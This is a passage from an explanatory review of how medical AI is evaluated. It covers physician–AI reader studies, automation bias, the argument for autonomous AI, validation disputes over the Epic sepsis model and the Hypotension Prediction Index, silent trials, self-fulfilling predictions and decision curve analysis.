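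GPT-4's answers also depended on whether it or the doctor went first. When doctors entered their own diagnoses along with the case, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of them in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. The list is a poor check on the doctors' diagnoses when it repeats them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system called CORA that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors answered multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time.

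| Study | Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, 2025 | Treatment and care decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Right diagnosis on the list | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

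The scales differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row. In each row, doctors did better with AI than without it, and AI alone did best, though in two of the trials its lead over doctors using AI was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of these models are now old. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) used GPT-5.4 and its own safety benchmark of 100 real consultations. In a crossover study, 101 generalists each wrote plans for six cases, for which specialists had already rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the chatbot per case and often left out valuable actions it had recommended. Adding those actions to the doctors' plans would have produced a higher score than either the doctors or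 the AI achieved. But that calculation uses the specialists' ratings to identify the valuable actions, and doctors don't have those ratings when they decide which suggestions to follow.

### Members of the public

AI can give more help to users who know less. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who had a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Members of the public might gain even more, because they know less medicine than students.

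*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots as medical assistants with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

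Given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users added more later. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, and even then users often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

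Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the user. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not indicate which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about studies such as MIRA's, in which software played the patient. Bean and colleagues tested chatbots from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another test with real users can show whether that is enough to close the gap.

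### Why a team can score below its better member

It seems odd that a doctor with a good adviser should do worse than the adviser. Suppose each case has one right answer and the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding. The final answer can be right because the AI is right and the doctor accepts its answer, or because the AI is wrong and the doctor corrects it. So

team accuracy = (share of cases the AI gets right × share of those the doctor accepts) + (share the AI gets wrong × share of those the doctor corrects).

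Here "accepts" includes cases in which the doctor had already reached the same answer. In an invented case, the AI is right 92% of the time, and the doctor accepts 75% of its right answers and corrects 50% of its wrong ones:

0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.73.

In 100 cases, this doctor rejects 23 of the AI's right answers and corrects 4 of its wrong ones. The team therefore scores 19 points below the AI, even though the doctor follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the doctor corrected every AI error but still rejected a quarter of the AI's right answers, the team would reach only 77%.

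A doctor working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right 92% of the time and the doctor corrects half its errors, the doctor has to accept more than about 96% of its right answers. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the threshold falls to about 79%. The threshold is higher for a more accurate AI because the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake.

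Chanda and colleagues reported the figures needed to fill in the formula. Of 736 decisions, CORA was right in 644, and the doctors' final answers were right in 577 of those, or 89.6%. CORA was wrong in 92, and the doctors were right in 31 of those, or 33.7%. That gives 0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337 = 0.826, the team's actual score. Had the doctors always known whether to trust CORA or their own first answer, they would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone.

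Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two (−0.23). Teams beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54).

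Two of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe had the same design and used an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

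*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of generative AI, used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. On average, teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen with a particular medical tool.

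In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person considered the AI's answer and made the final decision. Only three divided the work in advance, giving the AI some parts of the task and people the others. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. In the formula, it lowers the share of the AI's errors that the doctor corrects. The opposite mistake is rejecting good advice, and a change that reduces one can increase the other.

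Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that citations may do this. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support CORA, and 34.0% if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The counts are small, and the researchers did not randomise how convincing the citations were. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to see its citations as supporting it.

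Explanations of AI advice don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations of the advice.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether doctors would notice a faulty AI from its results. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

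The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. A comparison of recovery rates by label would then suggest that the AI had sorted the patients correctly, even though the whole difference came from the physicians following its labels.

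In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. Most of that error cannot be due to the AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The label accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

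The participants were self-reported doctors from a recruitment website. They knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, so deferring to it at first was reasonable. On a ward, a doctor would know more about the patient but would seldom see results so quickly or clearly.

### The argument for AI alone

If supervisors introduce more errors than they correct, it may be better to remove them. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), the JAMA article to which Ranji was responding. They argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at taking a history, listing diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, it will also be better than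 doctors working with AI. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors who rely on them lose skill. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that their argument relies on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, a doctor who wrongly overruled 1% of its right answers would add about 10 errors and could correct at most one. But this calculation counts all errors equally. If the corrected error would have killed a patient and the 10 added errors each led to an unnecessary blood test, the doctor would be worth keeping.

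The argument also depends on AI being better than doctors in practice, and most of the evidence for that comes from simulations. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. Of the studies that Medical Economics describes, only one involved real patients. In that 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. This is a large improvement in a process measure, but it doesn't show that the patients had fewer complications. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of real-world studies, which Emanuel blames on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment.

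"AI alone" in these experiments also involved a good deal of human work. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, clinicians wrote up the cases and researchers refined the prompt. In Bean and colleagues' study, much of the chatbots' advantage disappeared when ordinary people had to supply the information. The studies in which AMIE interviewed actors are better evidence for Emanuel's position, because AMIE gathered the history itself.

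The meta-analyses mainly cover arrangements in which a person reviews each of the AI's answers and may overrule it, so they do not show that a doctor must make a good AI worse. A hospital could instead let AI handle the cases on which it is reliable and send the rest to doctors, who would not see the AI's answer first. Too few experiments have tested such arrangements to show how well they work.

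Two of the four authors stand to gain if regulators and insurers accept autonomous AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their choice of studies and their forecast that AI will be ready to work alone in some settings by 2030, but they do not weaken the finding about teams, which comes from other researchers.

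The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest of its own, replied with a framework for the physician's role. Southwick reports that the framework makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that there is more to practicing medicine than performing a diagnostic test, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Diagnostic scores do leave out much of a doctor's work, but that doesn't show that doctors improve the decisions the experiments did measure, and patients' preferences are not evidence about their health. Trials that randomly assign patients to AI alone, to clinicians with AI and to usual care are needed to address the disagreement.

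### From scores to patients

Reader studies can show whether advice changes clinicians' decisions and whether it improves them. In the invented hospital, clinicians acted on 60% of the flags that gave them new information. Chanda and colleagues measured a similar rate, finding that doctors who were wrong adopted CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time. A hospital could use such a rate to estimate roughly how many patients a tool might help.

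The figure could be too high or too low for real care. Volunteers in a reader study have a few cases, a set time and an AI answer in front of them, while an alert on a busy ward competes with other work for doctors' attention. But doctors at work can examine the patient again, call a colleague or wait a day, which gives them more ways to catch an AI's mistake.

A higher score may also make little difference to safety. In the 2025 trial of treatment and care decisions, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, but raters judged that 7.7% of the answers written with it could lead to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. Wu and colleagues' scoring comes closer to what matters to patients because it gives more weight to errors that could do more harm, but it still relies on experts' predictions of harm. In the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision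 support system in primary care*, better written plans did not significantly reduce treatment failure among real patients.

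## Tests on past records and silent runs in hospitals

Reader studies depend on volunteers and rarely cover more than a few hundred cases. A hospital can use its existing records to test a model on many thousands of patients, which researchers call retrospective validation. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of studies of medical AI worked this way.

To validate a sepsis model, for example, researchers take the records of every adult who stayed in a hospital over a year or two. They write a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to the records and note when each patient first met it. They feed the model each patient's data as they stood at successive moments, or retrieve the scores that the hospital's software saved at the time. Then they choose which scores to count and compare them with whether and when patients developed sepsis. The study is an external validation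 if the model was built without that hospital's data. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI that reads medical images, which found that only 6% included an external validation.

Researchers can easily make mistakes when reconstructing the data a model would have had. Yang and colleagues warn that a record retrieved later may contain notes, test results and discharge codes that did not exist when the model would have made its prediction. A model that is given a discharge code for sepsis on a patient's first day will have an excellent AUROC but will not be useful in practice.

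Even a correct reconstruction contains the traces of clinicians' suspicions described earlier, and these can be highly predictive. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that saw only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published results of models that used full records. Images can contain similar traces. Kelly and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department. Part of the model's accuracy probably came from the staff's earlier judgment of how ill the patient was.

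### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software gives each patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83 from tests at three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 stays at their hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and sepsis occurred in 843 (12%) of them. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

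The researchers also compared the flags with what clinicians had done. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics. So about 22% of the correct flags might have sped up treatment, compared with the 37.5% that gave staff new information in the invented hospital. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

Epic replied that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise and would probably have identified those 183 in real-time use, TechTarget reported. The two sides also disagreed about what to count as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

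Results elsewhere were similar on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model's performance varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

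Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original on the same patients. False alarms were still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, so the 2021 findings were still relevant.

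### Which predictions count

A sepsis model may score one patient hundreds of times, so researchers have to decide which scores to use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this choice matters. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which the original Epic model's AUROC fell below chance. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at Michigan, using each patient's highest score from one of three periods.

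| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores that the model produced after the patient already had sepsis. Longer stays among patients with sepsis also raise it. They stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so at one score every 20 minutes they had about 800 chances of a high score, while the others had about 260.

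In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so a flag at this stage gave clinicians almost no information. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model did especially badly before doctors ordered blood cultures, which they often do when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before the first order. Some of the Epic model's decline must therefore have occurred because predicting earlier, with less data, is harder. But the Epic model's AUROC fell more, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that it also relied on clinicians' suspicions.

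The updated version does much better on this test, but its AUROC still depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first gave each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. The method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also left after a median of 4.7 hours, so many had little time to set off a false alarm.

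The researchers then tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to avoid overloading staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could mute a later, correct one.

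Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, with an AUROC of 0.75–0.85 when they scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The four health systems in their study had retrained the model, whereas Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model's score probably gained little from the fact that sepsis usually appears early.

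The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a retrained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and patients with minor problems are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Across all visits, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A difference between two products' published AUROCs may therefore come from different patients or different definitions of sepsis.

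### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Anaesthetists try to prevent low blood pressure during surgery because patients who have it are more likely to develop kidney failure or heart injury, or to die. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn them before it happens. The software calculates a number from 0 to 100 from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. A high number means the patient's mean arterial pressure is likely to drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

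*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a review, reports that the original validation found an AUROC of 0.95 for predictions 15 minutes ahead and 0.97 for predictions 5 minutes ahead. The dispute is about which moments the developers counted. They used moments before a drop in pressure as positive examples and only moments when the pressure was above 75 mmHg as negative examples, leaving out the range between 65 and 75. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms*, a later validation, followed a similar rule and also required negative examples to be at least 20 minutes from any drop.

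In an invented example, patients have a pressure of 70 mmHg at 100 moments, and 30 of them come shortly before a drop. The rule keeps those 30 and discards the other 70. A doctor who predicted a drop whenever the pressure was below 75 mmHg would never raise a false alarm in this test set, but in the operating theatre would raise 70 false alarms for every 30 correct warnings at 70 mmHg.

According to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, critics argue that the same selection trained the model mainly to track current blood pressure. The review cites research on 100 surgical patients in which the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with blood pressure at the same moment. If the critics are right, the index adds little to the pressure already shown on the monitor. Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), a team that included Edwards staff, acknowledged in *Clinically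 framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* that the original validation had excluded a zone of uncertainty. They said it was important that algorithms in clinical use reflect real-world data.

The useful comparison is between the index and an ordinary alarm set at a fixed blood pressure. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) designed a study to compare the two in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, measuring how much warning each gave, how many of its alerts were right and how many drops in blood pressure it missed. An algorithm can have a high AUROC and still give little warning. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* reports an AUROC of 0.95 in intensive care patients with COVID-19, but a median warning of about four minutes at the threshold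 that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

Rellum and colleagues note that randomised trials have found less hypotension when anaesthetists used the index. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports a pilot trial with 214 patients that did not find this reduction. A trial showing benefit over usual care would not settle the dispute about validation, because a simple alarm at 75 mmHg might also prompt anaesthetists to act sooner.

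### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patient data without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. Researchers can check whether the data reach the model in time and in the right form, and how many alerts staff would receive. They can also see whether the model is as accurate on current patients as it was on old records.

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto describe a model they built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery to clear an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out records. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50 on 523 kidneys, and it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

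The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the mix of left and right kidneys had changed. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem, because the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They had used these patients to find the fault, so they needed others to confirm the repair. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged nearly half of the unobstructed ones.

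Researchers can also use silent trials to answer practical questions. Kwong and colleagues found that clinicians could get a prediction in under a minute, and asked families how they felt about the use of AI in their child's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service in which chest X-ray software ran silently and the results were used to choose its settings and prepare safety documents.

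These trials have no standard length. Kwong and colleagues' first trial lasted about five months, Dutta and colleagues' about five and a half, and Tuttle and colleagues' eleven weeks. The number of cases matters more than the number of weeks. If a hospital admits 500 patients a week and 1 in 200 develops the condition, it will take 40 weeks to see 100 cases. Researchers may then have to wait to learn the outcomes. A run of a few months can also miss seasonal illness. A review of silent trials found that they varied widely in how researchers ran them and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

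A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output, since they never see it. Dutta and colleagues warn that good results at this stage do not necessarily mean that patients will benefit. Clinicians still influence the data in a silent trial. Their orders enter the record, so the model's predictions can reflect what they already suspect. Their treatment also prevents some of the events that the model predicts. If nurses notice that a patient is getting worse and prevent the event, a correct warning counts as a false alarm.

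### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once clinicians see a prediction and act on it, they may change the outcome that researchers use to check it. Measured accuracy can then fall as patients benefit more, or the reverse.

In an invented example, 200 patients with the same cancer all receive the same demanding treatment. A model puts 100 of them in a low-risk group, where 10 die, and 100 in a high-risk group, where 40 die. To calculate the AUROC, researchers compare every patient who died with every patient who survived, which gives 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs. The model ranks 40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs correctly, because the patient who died was in the high-risk group and the survivor was in the low-risk group. Another 3,300 pairs are ties, because both patients were in the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) ÷ 7,500 = 0.70.

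The hospital then shows the predictions to doctors, who decide that treatment is not worthwhile for people with a 40% risk of death. They stop treating the high-risk group, and 60 of the next 100 such patients die. The same calculation now gives (5,400 + 1,650) ÷ 9,100 = 0.77, so the model looks better even though 20 more patients have died.

The doctors misunderstood the model's prediction. Every patient in the original records had received treatment, so 40% was the risk of death with treatment. The records contained no information about the risk without it, which turned out to be 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such predictions harmful and self-fulfilling. The meaningless labels in Vinas and colleagues' experiments came to look informative in a similar way, because doctors acted on them.

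A useful alert can have the opposite effect. Suppose doctors respond to the high-risk label by monitoring patients more closely and treating complications earlier, and 15 patients in that group die instead of 40.

| What happens to the high-risk group | Deaths, low-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.70 |
| No treatment | 10 | 60 | 70 | 0.77 |
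| Usual treatment and closer monitoring | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0.56 |

The alert has saved 25 lives, but its AUROC is now close to chance. If doctors had prevented ten fewer deaths, the AUROC would have been higher. A hospital that judged its software by AUROC alone would keep the model that led doctors to withhold treatment and might switch off this alert.

An alert can also affect who counts as having the condition. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to order both for a patient who has some organ damage, the patient may count as a correct prediction even if the organ damage had another cause. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new Epic model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched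 versions. But all four health systems were already using alerts from the old model, so stable rates do not rule out an effect of alerts on the count.

### Monitoring a model in use

Hospitals need to keep checking a model because patients, equipment and treatments change. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring performance over time and retraining the model when necessary. The invented case shows why a change in AUROC is hard to interpret. A drop could mean that the software has a fault like the one in Toronto, or that staff are preventing the events it predicts.

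Calibration is a better clue. The cancer model predicted a 40% risk for the high-risk group, and the actual rate became 60% in one case and 15% in the other, so either change would prompt an investigation. But stable calibration does not prove benefit either, because if the same kinds of patients get the same risk scores and die at the same rates as before, the model has not reduced deaths in any risk group.

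Automatic retraining can make matters worse. If the hospital retrains the cancer model after doctors have stopped treating the high-risk group, it will predict a 60% risk for these patients, and doctors will have even more reason to withhold treatment. If the hospital retrains it after closer monitoring has cut deaths to 15, it will predict a 15% risk. Staff may then stop the monitoring, and deaths may return to 40. Whoever updates the model needs to know which patients had extra care because of its earlier predictions.

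A hospital should therefore track treatment and deaths in each risk group, along with the model's accuracy. To know what would have happened without the model, it also needs to compare these patients with similar ones whose clinicians do not see the output. It could hide the output for randomly chosen patients or wards, but that may be hard once staff depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals were relying on them for patient care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed tools, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

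## Calculating the expected benefit before a trial

A hospital that has tested a model on its own records knows how many of the model's flags would have been right and how many wrong. Before any patient's care changes, it can use those counts to estimate whether acting on the flags would do more good than harm.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin proposed a simple way to do this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start with the threshold probability, t, which is the lowest risk of illness at which a patient would choose treatment. At exactly that risk, the expected gain from treatment equals the expected loss:

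t × B = (1 − t) × H

Here B is what an ill patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses from it. Rearranging gives H/B = t/(1 − t). For a patient whose threshold is 20%, this is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so four unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one necessary treatment does good. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract false positives (FP) from true positives (TP) among n patients:

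net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the threshold is 20%. Model A flags 70 of the ill patients and 120 of the others, so its net benefit is 0.07 − 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.04. Model B flags 80 of the ill patients and 220 of the others, so its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.025. B finds ten more ill patients than A, but its 100 extra false alarms cancel out 25 true positives. Treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.125, and treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

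The score is measured in true positives, so a score of 0.04 is as good as finding 40 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the score to the profit of a wine trader who buys in euros and sells in dollars. When the usual practice is to treat everyone, they recommend counting the treatments avoided. Model A scores 0.165 more than treating everyone. Dividing this by 0.25 gives 0.66, so using the model is as good as sparing 660 of every 1,000 patients an unnecessary treatment without missing anyone who is ill.

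Patients disagree about the threshold, so researchers calculate net benefit for a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. The table shows the net benefit of Models A and B at different thresholds, assuming that each model gives only yes-or-no answers and therefore flags the same patients at every threshold.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one true positive | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
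|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.040 | 0.025 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.019 | −0.014 | −0.286 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −0.010 | −0.067 | −0.500 |

Treating everyone is best at thresholds below about 3%, using Model B is best between 3% and 9%, and using Model A is best between 9% and 37%. Above 37%, treating nobody is best.

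If a model produces a risk score, the counts also change with the threshold, because the model flags only patients whose predicted risk reaches it. Poor calibration therefore lowers net benefit even when the ranking of patients is perfect. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

The effect of treatment enters the calculation through the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking at 5%. Vickers and colleagues want researchers to agree on a reasonable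 range of thresholds before looking at the curve, and say people often mistakenly choose the threshold at which the model looks best.

Researchers can also deduct the harm or trouble of using the model. If doctors would give a perfect test to at most 100 patients to find one case, the deduction is 1/100, and Model A's score falls from 0.04 to 0.03. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from choices between two options to a continuum of decisions.

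Vickers and colleagues argue that a doctor should choose the option with the highest expected value even if its advantage isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus that has been quicker on average. This makes sense when someone has to choose now. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a trial also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, and Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help with that.

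Comparing a model with treating everyone can show that an accurate model adds no benefit. Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, built a model that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within a year, so that doctors can offer them care at home. Clinicians agreed on quality-of-life scores, with lower numbers better. Home care scored −1 for everyone who received it. Giving it to a patient who survived the year added 0.5, and withholding it from one who died added 1. Home care therefore gives a better score even for patients who survive, at −0.5 compared with 0 without it. On these scores everyone should have home care, so the model adds no benefit despite its AUROC of 0.804. The scores for healthcare costs also favour home care for everyone. Yu and colleagues offer the values only as an illustration, but the example shows how much a model's calculated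 benefit depends on them.

### What clinicians would have done anyway

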